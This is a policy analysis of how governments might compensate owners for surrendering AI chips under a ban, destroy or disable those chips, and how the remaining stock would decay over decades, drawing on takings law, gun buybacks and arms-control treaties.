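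## Paying owners to give up their chips

A company that can keep using its chips under inspection has a reason to cooperate with a ban. The owner of a small cluster has less reason, because they would have to move the hardware if they declared it, and inspectors might never find it otherwise. Paying these owners gives them more reason to come forward.

### Forms of payment

The appendix to MIRI's draft describes several kinds of payment. A government can buy chips outright and install them in a monitored facility, or let owners retain ownership of chips housed there, perhaps with subsidized electricity. It can also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that it can certify their destruction before anyone repairs them.

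Scher and colleagues think these programs could accomplish much of the chip consolidation. They rate the programs as very useful for clusters of about 16 and 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, and give no rating for larger clusters. This pattern makes sense because a startup can hide 40 chips in a back room far more easily than Microsoft can hide a data center. Each payment also creates a record of who had which chips, and governments could share that record with foreign inspectors.

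Subsidizing hosting is much cheaper than buying the chips. An H100 needs about one kilowatt including cooling, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, free electricity would cost the government about $700 a year per chip. Stoa's price of $25,860 per chip would cover about 37 years of electricity. Many owners would also prefer to keep their hardware.

Governments could recover part of what they pay for the chips by renting them out for permitted work. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists, who would be natural customers.

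An amnesty would let people declare smuggled or unregistered chips until a fixed date without being prosecuted. Without one, some owners would have to confess to a crime to join the register. Paying for these chips would reward smuggling, but a government could offer hosting and immunity without cash. It would also have to convince owners that no second amnesty would follow, or many would wait for one.

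### What a full buyout would cost

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of what buyers have spent. Epoch AI lists the company's revenue from AI computing hardware as $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in 2024, $102.3 billion in 2025 and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The total from February 2022 to October 2025 is $263.5 billion.

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or 93 percent, came from data centers. The data-center figure includes networking equipment. If computing hardware made up 80 to 85 percent of it, as in recent years, sales of that hardware came to $86 billion to $91 billion for the quarter, about a third of the earlier total.

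Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $62.3 billion, $75.2 billion and $89.0 billion for the quarters ending in January, April and July 2026. With the quarter ending in October, the total for the four quarters is $334.1 billion, more than the $309.2 billion of the previous fifteen. By late October 2026, buyers had spent about $540 billion on Nvidia's computing hardware alone.

Other manufacturers' chips would raise the bill. Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If they cost as much per unit of computing as Nvidia's chips, they would add at least a quarter to the bill, bringing it to about $675 billion. Google probably pays less per unit than that, but the total leaves out chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total is close to the $700 billion that the US Congress authorized in 2008 to buy troubled assets from banks.

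The original price is only one possible basis for payment. Chips lose value as they age, and a ban would lower their value further by removing some of their uses. The table compares three valuations of Nvidia's chips.

| Basis for payment | Assumption | Cost of Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | 80–85% of recent data-center revenue is for computing hardware | $540 billion |
| Current value | chips lose a fifth of their original price each year | $400 billion |
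| Value after a ban | prices fall by another three-quarters | $100 billion |

The second row is uncertain because dealers' prices don't fall steadily. In 2026, dealers were asking nearly the original price for H100s but less than half of it for used A100s. The row is also uncertain because nobody has tried to sell millions of chips at once.

The third row depends even more on the terms of the ban. If governments allowed only scientific computing, most chips might be worth little more than scrap. But if people could still run existing models while governments capped chip production, a shortage could keep prices high. Owners would then lose less, and few would need compensation.

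All three estimates leave out the rest of the equipment. A complete eight-chip H100 server costs 38 percent more than the chips alone, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI. Data-center buildings and power connections would add to the cost, though owners could use some of them for other work.

MIRI's draft avoids most of this cost by leaving large data centers privately owned. Suppose small clusters hold 1 percent of the projected stock at the end of 2026, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. Buying those chips would cost about $7 billion at the average original cost implied by the $675 billion total, or $14 billion at Stoa's H100 price. Governments that consider superintelligence a threat to human survival could afford either amount.

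A full buyout would also be harder to defend politically. Five of the world's richest companies hold 71 percent of the capacity, so they would receive roughly $480 billion of the $675 billion.

### When American law requires payment

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government can take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use this power to centralize chips. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, raised the same requirement in response to calls for the public to reclaim the wealth of AI companies.

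The government would almost certainly have to pay owners if it ordered them to hand over their chips, but probably not if it only limited training. The hardest case to predict is a permanent shutdown that left the chips with their owners.

*TakeTok*, a legal comment on the TikTok ban, reviews the main Supreme Court cases on government takings of private property. The government had to pay when it took over an electrical plant in the First World War and coal mines in the Second. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court confirmed that the right to compensation covers movable goods as well as land.

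The Court has treated restrictions on use differently. In the nineteenth century, it let Kansas ban the production and sale of beer without compensating a brewer, reasoning that a state does not take property when it forbids uses that endanger health, morals or safety. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to direct resources to copper, and the Court again found no taking. A government banning large training runs could make a similar argument about safety.

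But a restriction can go so far that it counts as a taking. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a rule may automatically require compensation if it destroys all of a property's economic value. Judges disagree about whether this applies to anything besides land. In other cases, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner had reasonable expectations when investing, and how closely the rule resembles an ordinary seizure.

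Chip owners would have a strong argument that they bought their chips expecting to be able to use them. The government has restricted chip exports since 2022, but it has let American companies use chips freely at home and has encouraged them to build data centers. The argument would be weaker for anyone who bought chips after the government announced a ban.

Recent weapons cases favor the government. In 2018, the United States classified bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, as machine guns, and owners had to destroy or surrender them. A federal appeals court denied compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because Congress had banned machine guns long before. No existing law makes it illegal to own an H100, so the government would have a weaker case for refusing to pay owners of AI chips.

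Owners could also seek compensation for inspection equipment. In a 1982 case about cable-television equipment on an apartment building, the Supreme Court ruled that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking even if it is small. Cameras and network taps installed in private data centers might qualify, although the compensation would probably be modest. A 2021 decision, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, suggests that the government can avoid much of this problem by making inspection a condition of a license.

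A government that considered superintelligence an imminent danger might claim an emergency exception to the duty to pay compensation. During the Japanese invasion of the Philippines, American forces destroyed private oil supplies to keep them from the enemy, and the Court denied the owners compensation. But *TakeTok* finds that this exception has required an actual war and an immediate need. A planned ban with a 120-day timetable would be hard to fit into it.

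### How the length of a ban affects compensation

A temporary restriction is usually easier to defend than a permanent one. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, partly because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. Chips would not recover their value, and if they lose a fifth of their original price each year, a five-year shutdown costs the owner as much as a permanent one.

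The government could rent the chips instead of buying them, but this would make sense only if the halt lasted a few months or rents fell sharply. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 would cost about $24,000 a year, so a two-year lease would cost more than buying the chip.

The government also might not be able to lower its bill by announcing a ban and waiting for chip prices to fall. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power* (1961), the Supreme Court held that compensation must ignore losses caused by the prospect of the taking. If judges treated the ban and the later purchase as one project, owners could claim the higher value their chips had before the announcement. Congress would have a better case for paying less if it restricted training for safety reasons and bought chips years later under a separate program.

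These disputes could take far longer than the deadlines in MIRI's draft allow. Musser recommends building a compensation procedure into any AI law that might take property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a court struck down an entire Massachusetts tobacco law that offered no way to get compensation. The Supreme Court upheld a pesticide law that sent disagreements over payment to arbitration first. Owners could already seek compensation for a federal ban in the Court of Federal Claims, so judges would have less reason to stop the ban while they decided the amount.

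### How China differs

China's constitution also provides for compensation when the state takes private property in the public interest. But Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws as unconstitutional, so the government could order owners to surrender their chips and settle the price later. It also directly controls some large owners, including the state telecommunications companies.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021 shows a risk of this approach. The government closed the mines without a national buyback, and operators shipped many of their specialized machines abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's reported share of the world's mining power fell from almost half to zero by July, then returned to about a fifth within months, apparently because miners had resumed in secret. The data rely on miners' apparent internet addresses, so the reported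 zero may have been wrong. Still, the Chinese government could not make all the owners comply, even with its legal powers.

### What gun buybacks achieved

Australia and New Zealand are the best-known examples of governments buying goods they had just banned. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, as well as pump-action shotguns, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. Both countries required owners to hand in the banned guns, paid for them, and offered an amnesty.

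| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns surrendered | about 640,000 | about 61,000, including some modified to be legal |
| Paid to owners | over A$300 million | about NZ$120 million, including parts |
| Average per gun | about A$500 | about NZ$2,000 |
| Estimated share kept | unknown | up to about 64% |

The estimate for New Zealand comes from the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, which opposed the program and put the number of newly banned guns at 170,000. The country's Auditor-General could not determine what share of the banned guns had been handed in because New Zealand had no register of most guns. Running the program also cost up to NZ$35 million, about twice the original estimate.

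Several Australian states had not registered rifles and shotguns either. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission estimated in 2016 that the country still had at least 260,000 illegal guns. If all of these were banned guns kept since 1996, owners would have surrendered about 71 percent of their banned guns. This figure is only illustrative, because some of the illegal guns had other origins and the buyback may have missed other guns that later disappeared. Another amnesty in 2017, without a national buyback, brought in about 57,000 guns.

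A buyback can collect a large number of items within a year, but without a register nobody can tell how many remain. Governments should therefore collect sales records before they start buying back chips, so that officials can compare the number they buy with the number manufacturers sold.

Australia also shows that owners may spend the money on replacements. Philip Alpers of the University of Sydney estimated that imports had brought the number of guns back to its 1996 level by about 2016, although most of the new guns were types that remained legal. Chip owners could buy replacements too unless governments controlled the production of new chips.

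Chips should be easier to buy back than guns in some respects. Most belong to a few companies with accountants and lawyers, and large clusters need power and cooling that are hard to hide. A hidden chip would also become outdated or fail much sooner than a hidden rifle, which works for decades.

The comparison is too optimistic in other ways. A gun seldom earns its owner any money, but an H100 can earn thousands of dollars a year, so its owner would give up income as well as the chip. Thousands of hidden chips can also work together on one forbidden model. A gun buyback that missed 1 percent of the guns would be a great success, but a ban that missed even 1 percent of the chips could leave enough for a dangerous project. The governments of both countries also wanted to collect the guns, whereas a government hiding its own AI project would not want to pay people to reveal its chips.

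### Setting the price

Owners tend to sell what they value least. In 2003 Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos called the Australian program "a massive buyback of low-risk guns", because it mainly collected types that criminals seldom used. A chip program could have the same problem. If a government paid $10,000 for any data-center chip, people would hand in used A100s, which cost $2,800 to $4,500 in early 2026, and keep their H100s.

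Paying by computing capacity would help only partly. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's capacity, but its price had fallen further, to between a tenth and a sixth of Stoa's H100 price, so A100 owners would still be the first to sell. Paying this way would let the government remove more capacity per dollar, but the newest and most efficient chips would remain.

A list of prices by model and condition would be better. New Zealand paid 95 percent of a gun's base price if it was new or nearly new, 70 percent if it was used and 25 percent if it was in poor condition. For chips, officials would have to test the hardware and update the prices often. They should also pay only if the owner surrenders or declares the whole cluster. Otherwise, someone with 25 H100s could sell nine and keep the other 16 without having them inspected.

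Broken chips need a separate price, high enough to compete with what repair shops pay for their memory and other parts. Officials would have to check that each board still had those parts, or owners could sell them first and then get paid again for the board.

A guaranteed price can also encourage companies to make and buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and uses a price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the version in Nvidia's server systems. If the government promised to refund the purchase price, buyers could keep ordering chips without worrying about the ban, and Nvidia would keep the profit. At the late-2026 sales rate, each quarter between the promise and the buyback could add about $90 billion to the government's cost for Nvidia's chips alone.

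The simplest remedy is to pay only for chips that owners had bought before the announcement. Governments would need to set the cutoff date without warning and check purchase dates against manufacturers' records, since sellers could easily backdate an invoice. Governments could still offer to host chips bought later, so that their owners had some reason to declare them.

### Competing with the black market

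A secret project can pay far more per chip than a government that has to buy from everyone. In late November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for an eight-chip B300 server. If each chip equals about 2.3 H100s, a secret project could buy 10,000 H100-equivalents at that price for about $1.8 billion. Paying the same price for the 530,000 H100-equivalents in small clusters would cost governments almost $100 billion.

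Raising the official price is therefore a poor defense against a wealthy defector. It would also tempt owners to hold out for a better offer. Governments can do more by making illegal sales risky through large penalties and sting operations.

Rewards for informants would be cheaper than raising the price paid to every owner. A technician who reveals a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could receive $1 million, or $1,000 per chip, which is much less than the chips are worth. Rewards would also reach people who know about the chips but don't own them. Like other whistleblower programs, they would work less well against small or state-run projects.

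Payment is most useful for ordinary owners who don't plan to break the ban but would otherwise lose money. If most of them sell or register their chips, anyone who does want to break the ban has fewer people to buy from, and the police have fewer suspects.

### Loans secured on chips

A company that has pledged its chips as collateral may not be free to sell them. CoreWeave, for example, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them.

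Suppose a company buys 1,000 H100s for $28 million, borrowing $20 million of it. A ban then removes most of its customers, and the government offers $15 million for the chips while the company still owes the full $20 million. The lender is entitled to the whole payment, and the company still owes $5 million. Its managers gain nothing by selling, so they may prefer to wait, hide the chips or look for a black-market buyer.

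A buyback therefore has to include the lenders. The government could pay them directly in exchange for canceling the rest of the debt, and leave the owner a small share of the money as a reason to cooperate. Lenders might accept this because they would otherwise have to seize chips that few people could legally use.

American law gives lenders their own claim to compensation if the government seizes their collateral. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took over unfinished Navy boats and left suppliers unable to enforce their liens. The Supreme Court held that the suppliers had lost property and were owed compensation. A rule that limited training without seizing the chips would give lenders a much weaker case, even if it bankrupted the borrower.

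Many lenders also rely on the borrower's contracts with AI developers. If a ban ended those contracts, a cloud company could default even if its chips were undamaged and kept in an inspected facility. Many such defaults could spread losses to banks, insurers and pension funds, so governments might need to delay loan repayments during the first months of a ban.

Lenders' records could give inspectors another way to find chips that a borrower failed to declare. Before making a loan against equipment, lenders usually want a list of the equipment and its location, and American lenders file public notices of their claims on it.

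## Destroying or disabling chips

A government that buys or confiscates chips has to decide how thoroughly to put them out of use. It faces the same decision when inspectors order a private owner to shut down a site. Destroying the chips is the most drastic option, and several milder ones allow the chips to be used again later.

### Degrees of disablement

The table ranks five measures roughly by how hard they are to undo. The times are rough estimates for an owner with trained staff, based partly on how long CoreWeave takes to install new hardware.

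| Measure | Time to reverse | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the power and seal the racks | minutes to hours | seals are intact, racks are cold and draw no power |
| Remove network cables and switches | days to weeks | ports are empty and sealed, parts are in a guarded store |
| Lock the chips with firmware | seconds with the key, unknown without it | a random sample of chips refuses to work |
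| Store chips apart from their servers | weeks to three months | counts and serial numbers match at both places |
| Destroy the chips | impossible, so the owner needs new chips | inspectors watch and examine the remains |

A seal shows that someone has opened a rack but doesn't stop them, so a large site would still need its cameras or resident inspectors. Removing the site's large power transformers would delay a restart much longer, because new ones can take years to arrive. But that would also cut power to any ordinary servers in the building.

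Removing the network prevents large training runs and leaves each server working on its own. This measure is weak if the owner can buy replacement cables and switches, which every data center uses.

A firmware lock would be the most convenient measure, but no current chip has one that is secure enough. A test can show that a chip is locked today, but it cannot rule out that the owner has a second key. Manufacturers could in principle make a lock permanent by burning out tiny fuses inside the chip. This would be close to destroying the chip, though an inspector could not see the blown fuses from the outside.

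Storing parts separately works best if the stored part is the hardest to replace. For AI hardware that is the chip, since many companies can build servers. Britain similarly kept the gun turrets from two warships it converted into aircraft carriers in the 1920s, and later installed them on HMS Vanguard, a battleship completed in 1946. Stored chips would become outdated much sooner than gun turrets, but they could still be useful after a halt of a few years.

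### Destruction certificates

Article V of MIRI's draft treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working until the Coalition Technical Body has arranged for their destruction to be certified. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight. The state must use an approved method and submit a destruction certificate, whose details the draft leaves to an annex.

A limit on AI chips is easier to enforce if owners are not allowed to destroy them, because a false report of destruction is an easy way to hide chips. Suppose the operator of 100,000 H100s reports that 3 percent failed and went to a scrapyard, but actually sends them to a secret site. Those 3,000 chips could reach the Strict Threshold in about four days. Inspectors who subtracted them from the number sold would find nothing missing.

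A useful certificate would record each chip's identifiers, the place, date and method of destruction, and the weight of the remains. Officials from two rival governments should sign it. They would also need to know that each object destroyed was the chip listed. Inspectors can identify a working chip by its cryptographic key, but they can't do this with a broken one, so a cheat could hand over a broken counterfeit with a copied serial number. Before broken chips are destroyed, inspectors could open a sample of them and examine the silicon under a microscope.

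The rule also has to require certificates for any faulty chips that customers return to the manufacturer. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective chip under a warranty that normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

The draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, so taken literally, it would make gamers wait for an inspector before throwing away a graphics card. Limiting certificates to data-center chips would be more realistic, but it would not cover gaming cards, which some repair shops use to build AI hardware.

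### Repair and salvage

Broken AI chips are valuable enough to support a repair industry. In July 2025, about a dozen Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China, mostly H100s and A100s. One company was repairing up to 500 chips a month and testing them in a room that could hold 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, about 5 to 10 percent of the price of a new H100. Another could repair up to 200 a month.

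At full capacity, those two companies could return 8,400 chips to service in a year. That is close to 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which satellites begin to detect data centers reliably. The repair companies' growth suggests that their customers consider restricted chips worth using without Nvidia's support, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that doing so is a "nonstarter".

Many failures leave most of the chip intact. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that the leading cause of failures in data-center GPUs is faults in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. The processor in a chip with faulty memory may still work.

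Workshops also move parts to new boards. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers stripping gaming cards and mounting the processor and memory on boards designed for servers. In Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, a technician doubles an RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes during such a move, using spare memory from defective cards. The kit includes a bare board and a cooler, but the work takes specialized soldering skills. According to Wccftech's *A huge inventory of GeForce RTX 5090*, Chinese workshops have also converted many of the newer RTX 5090 cards.

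High-bandwidth memory is harder to reuse because the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the processor. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) describes how several Taiwanese companies reportedly got around this by attaching the memory loosely to very simple processors, which export rules allowed them to ship, so that buyers in China could remove it. This shows how much buyers want the memory, but it doesn't show that anyone can cheaply recover it from an ordinary H100, which isn't designed for the memory to be removed.

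These cases support MIRI's ban on salvaging or reselling parts without permission. If an owner could sell the memory and processors from 1,000 chips as scrap, a repair shop might use them to rebuild several hundred working chips, none of which would appear in Nvidia's sales records.

### Which parts to destroy

The processor is the essential part to destroy, because very few factories can make a replacement. Cracking its silicon is enough to ruin it, since nobody can reconnect billions of broken circuits.

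Inspectors should destroy the memory too. Grunewald and Akula estimate that memory accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and a shortage of it limits Chinese chip production. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of memory from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also have eight stacks, alongside two processor dies, according to Epoch AI. Punching one hole through the middle of a Blackwell chip could leave most of the memory undamaged, so an approved method would have to break all eight stacks and both dies or shred the whole package.

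Circuit boards are easy to replace, as the gaming-card workshops show, so destroying them adds little if the processor and memory are gone. The same is mostly true of racks, cooling and power equipment. MIRI's draft includes these in its definition of "AI hardware", but its rule on destruction certificates covers only chips. Limiting the rule to chips seems right, because ordinary servers can use the other equipment. Leaving that equipment in place would let a state that obtained new chips install them in weeks instead of first building a data center. But inspectors would know where the existing data centers were and could keep visiting them.

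### How much material there is

Epoch AI's sales table adds up to about 20.7 million individual chips sold from the start of 2022 to late 2025, with the last quarter incomplete. This is close to the total in H100-equivalents because the many weaker chips roughly balance the stronger ones. Another year of sales at the 2025 rate would bring the number to about 30 million.

The weight depends on how much of the equipment governments destroy. A single processor die can be no larger than about 850 square millimeters, and a standard silicon wafer is 0.775 millimeters thick, so the largest die weighs about 1.5 grams:

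8.5 cm² × 0.0775 cm × 2.33 g/cm³ = 1.5 grams

Including its memory, an H100 contains roughly 3 grams of silicon and a Blackwell chip roughly 5. The table's other rows are calculated as if every chip were an H100, which weighs about 1.2 kilograms as a plug-in card. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. Its weight per chip, about 16 kilograms, is close to that of a whole standard server, which is 15.8 kilograms according to *Expert Assessment* (2025).

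| What governments destroy | Weight per chip | Weight of 20.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory | 3 to 5 grams | 60 to 100 tonnes |
| Whole card | 1.2 kilograms | 25,000 tonnes |
| Whole server | 16 kilograms | 340,000 tonnes |

The silicon from all the AI chips sold by late 2025 would fit in a few trucks. Scrapping the servers too would add about half a percent to one year's electronic waste worldwide, which was 62 million tonnes in 2022.

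Labor would be a larger problem than weight. To destroy 20.7 million chips within the draft's 120 days, governments would have to process over 170,000 a day. Twenty presses would be enough if each broke one chip every ten seconds around the clock. But removing the chips from their servers, at ten minutes per chip, would take technicians 3.5 million hours, or almost three months for 5,000 people.

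The waste is hazardous if scrapyards handle it badly. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists lead, cadmium and mercury in discarded AI hardware, along with recoverable gold, silver, palladium and copper. Most of the metal is outside the silicon. In the materials that *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) lists for its use of A100s, copper makes up about 94 percent of the weight and silicon about 1 percent.

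Scarce metals follow the same pattern. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates how much each part of a graphics card depletes the world's metals, counting rare ones more heavily. It attributes only about 0.1 percent of an A100 card's total to the processor and memory. Inspectors could therefore shred those chips and let recyclers recover nearly all the valuable metal from the boards and heat sinks. This would require an exception to the salvage ban, which the draft lets the technical body grant.

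### What earlier treaties destroyed

Governments have destroyed large stocks of weapons under three treaties that resemble what a chip agreement would need.

| Treaty | What governments agreed to destroy | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | dozens of capital ships | February 1925 | mostly on time |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (INF), 1987 | 2,692 missiles | June 1991 | May 1991 |
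| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents | April 2007, extendable to 2012 | July 2023 |

The Washington treaty limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five naval powers. The American proposal that led to it called for scrapping 66 ships, including unfinished ones. The treaty named the ships to be scrapped and gave navies six months from its entry into force in August 1923 to make them unfit for combat by removing the guns and either the side armor or the engines. Navies then had another year to sink the ships, break them up or, in a few cases, turn them into targets. Japan sank the unfinished battleship Tosa about a week before the final deadline.

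The treaty provided no inspectors, but other governments could follow the scrapping because a battleship is hard to hide and shipyards broke up many of them in plain view. The treaty also allowed the United States and Japan to convert some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, a use of the hulls that became more important than the one it restricted. Two of Japan's conversions, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

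Verification was much stricter under the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and the sites where they kept them. Inspectors checked the lists before destruction began, then watched crews burn, blow up, crush or launch the missiles. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, all within three years.

The INF Treaty let each side remove a missile's nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying the missile. The United States later reused nuclear components from its Pershing II warheads in bombs. A chip agreement with a similar exception would let owners keep the processors and destroy only the boards.

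Destroying chemical weapons took far longer. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons monitored the destruction plants continuously. Russia, which had declared the largest stock, finished in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The United States had to build specialized plants, and people living near several storage sites opposed burning the weapons. Chips would be much easier to destroy safely, because industrial shredders already exist and broken processors wouldn't endanger nearby towns.

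All three treaties specified what counted as destroyed, and the two later ones let inspectors compare the remains with an agreed list. Chips suit this approach because they have identifiers and leave recognizable fragments, but their number makes inspection harder. Under the INF Treaty, crews destroyed two or three missiles a day, so inspectors could watch each one. If 170,000 chips were destroyed a day, inspectors would have to seal whole batches, check random samples and film the rest.

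The Washington treaty's two stages would also work well for chips. Governments could switch the chips off and remove them from their servers within weeks, then destroy them over a year or two. This would take the chips out of use early without making inspectors rush the certificates.

Inspectors can watch a country destroy everything it declared and still miss what it did not declare. In 1990 it became known that the Soviet Union had supplied East Germany and other allies with dozens of SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty covered but the Soviet Union had not declared. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, and other countries helped destroy them. In 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. A government could likewise destroy a million chips in front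 of cameras and keep 20,000 undeclared ones in a warehouse.

### What destruction cannot reach

Destroying every declared chip would leave existing models intact. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using the ones already published. People can also train a published model further instead of starting from scratch. Sixteen H100s would reach the draft's limit on further training in about ten weeks. If owners could keep clusters of that size, destroying the large ones would not prevent such training.

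Even if the chips were destroyed, the design files and the engineers who understand them would remain. These would save anyone who broke the ban years of research, though building new chips without existing factories would still be slow.

Making new chips could be the fastest way to undo the destruction. At the projected 2026 rate of 33 million H100-equivalents a year, manufacturers would need about seven months to replace the entire stock sold by the end of 2025. Even if the United States and its allies stopped production, China would keep some capacity to make chips. Grunewald and Akula estimate that Chinese companies could make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, though they call the figure highly uncertain.

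The naval powers understood this problem in 1922, so along with scrapping ships, they agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years. They then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The INF Treaty also banned the production of missiles, but it could not remove the knowledge of how to build them. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of developing and deploying a new missile of the banned type.

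## What happens to the stock over decades

Chips that aren't destroyed eventually wear out. Whether today's chips would still concern governments in 2040 or 2050 depends on how fast they fail, how many new ones governments allow, and how much more the surviving chips can do as algorithms improve.

The stock changes each year according to a simple equation:

next year's stock = this year's stock − failures − retirements + permitted replacements

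All four quantities are in H100-equivalents. Failures are chips that break and nobody repairs. Retirements are working chips that owners give up and inspectors watch being destroyed. A chip that its owner puts in a warehouse is still part of the stock. Replacements are new chips that governments let factories make.

If the same share of chips fails every year and nobody retires or replaces any, the equation becomes:

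stock after t years = initial stock × (1 − yearly loss)^t

So far, growth has hidden these losses, because most chips are too young to have worn out.

### Accounting, economic and physical life

Estimates of how long AI chips last often disagree because they measure different things. A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost in the books. Cloud companies typically assumed about six years before the AI boom, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. On the CITP Blog, Kshirsagar argues that five or six years is too long, because a chip stays competitive for the most advanced work for only one or two years.

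A chip's economic life is how long it pays to keep running it instead of replacing it. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an investor's claim that the hardware can become worthless in as little as three years. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) said chips can train large language models for 18 months to three years, then do lighter work for several more years.

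A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good, which can be much later. In Epoch AI's 2025 model of Nvidia's installed chips, the Volta generation's share of total computing capacity fell from 96 percent in early 2020 to 2 percent at the end of 2024. Only about a quarter of Volta's own capacity had disappeared by then, and the rest of the decline came from newer chips being added.

A ban that stopped production would therefore lengthen the chips' economic life. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years, but that is in a market where Nvidia releases a better chip every year. Without newer chips to buy, owners would probably run the old ones until they broke.

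### How often chips fail

The best-known failure data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times and faulty memory 72 times, according to notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. If every one of these faults had ruined a chip, the yearly loss would be:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9 percent

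The true figure for new chips is probably lower, because a chip that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart.

Some evidence about how chips age comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 18,688 Nvidia processors from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* examines a study of their survival. In the coolest part of the machine, over 95 percent of the processors lasted three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of those nearest the cold air still worked, as did more than 60 percent of those highest in the same cage. These figures imply yearly losses of less than 2 percent nearest the cold air and about 8 percent at the top of the cage.

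More recent evidence is less systematic. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Amazon may have kept some of those servers running by swapping in spare chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system with A100s and H100s, and projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures. This projection is based on downtime, so it doesn't show how many chips broke permanently.

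A much shorter estimate, that heavily used chips last one to three years, has circulated widely. It comes from an unnamed Google architect quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Goedecke traced the quote to what appears to be a paid interview for investors, in which experts have a reason to sound certain, so the estimate deserves little weight against the Titan data.

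### Twenty million chips with production stopped

Epoch AI's model assumes that chips last five years on average, roughly midway between published estimates of three and nine, and that most fail within a few years of that average. This assumption had little effect on the model's total for early 2025, which was about 4 million H100-equivalents with an average of either five or nine years and 3 million with an average of three. The assumed lifespan would affect the total far more after production stopped.

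The table starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The last column uses Epoch AI's assumption and, for simplicity, treats every chip as new at the start.

| Years without production | 5% lost each year | 9% lost each year | Average life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.5 million (77%) | 12.5 million (62%) | 10 million (50%) |
| 10 | 12 million (60%) | 7.8 million (39%) | under 10,000 |
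| 20 | 7.2 million (36%) | 3 million (15%) | almost none |
| 30 | 4.3 million (21%) | 1.2 million (6%) | almost none |

A constant yearly loss means that a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is probably too optimistic about old hardware. But the last column implies that only a quarter of the chips would survive six years, which is hard to reconcile with Titan, where more than 60 percent did even in the warmer positions of its coolest section. Governments planning a ban should assume that many chips will last a decade and not rely on faster wear. The figures for twenty and thirty years are extrapolations, since no large AI cluster is that old.

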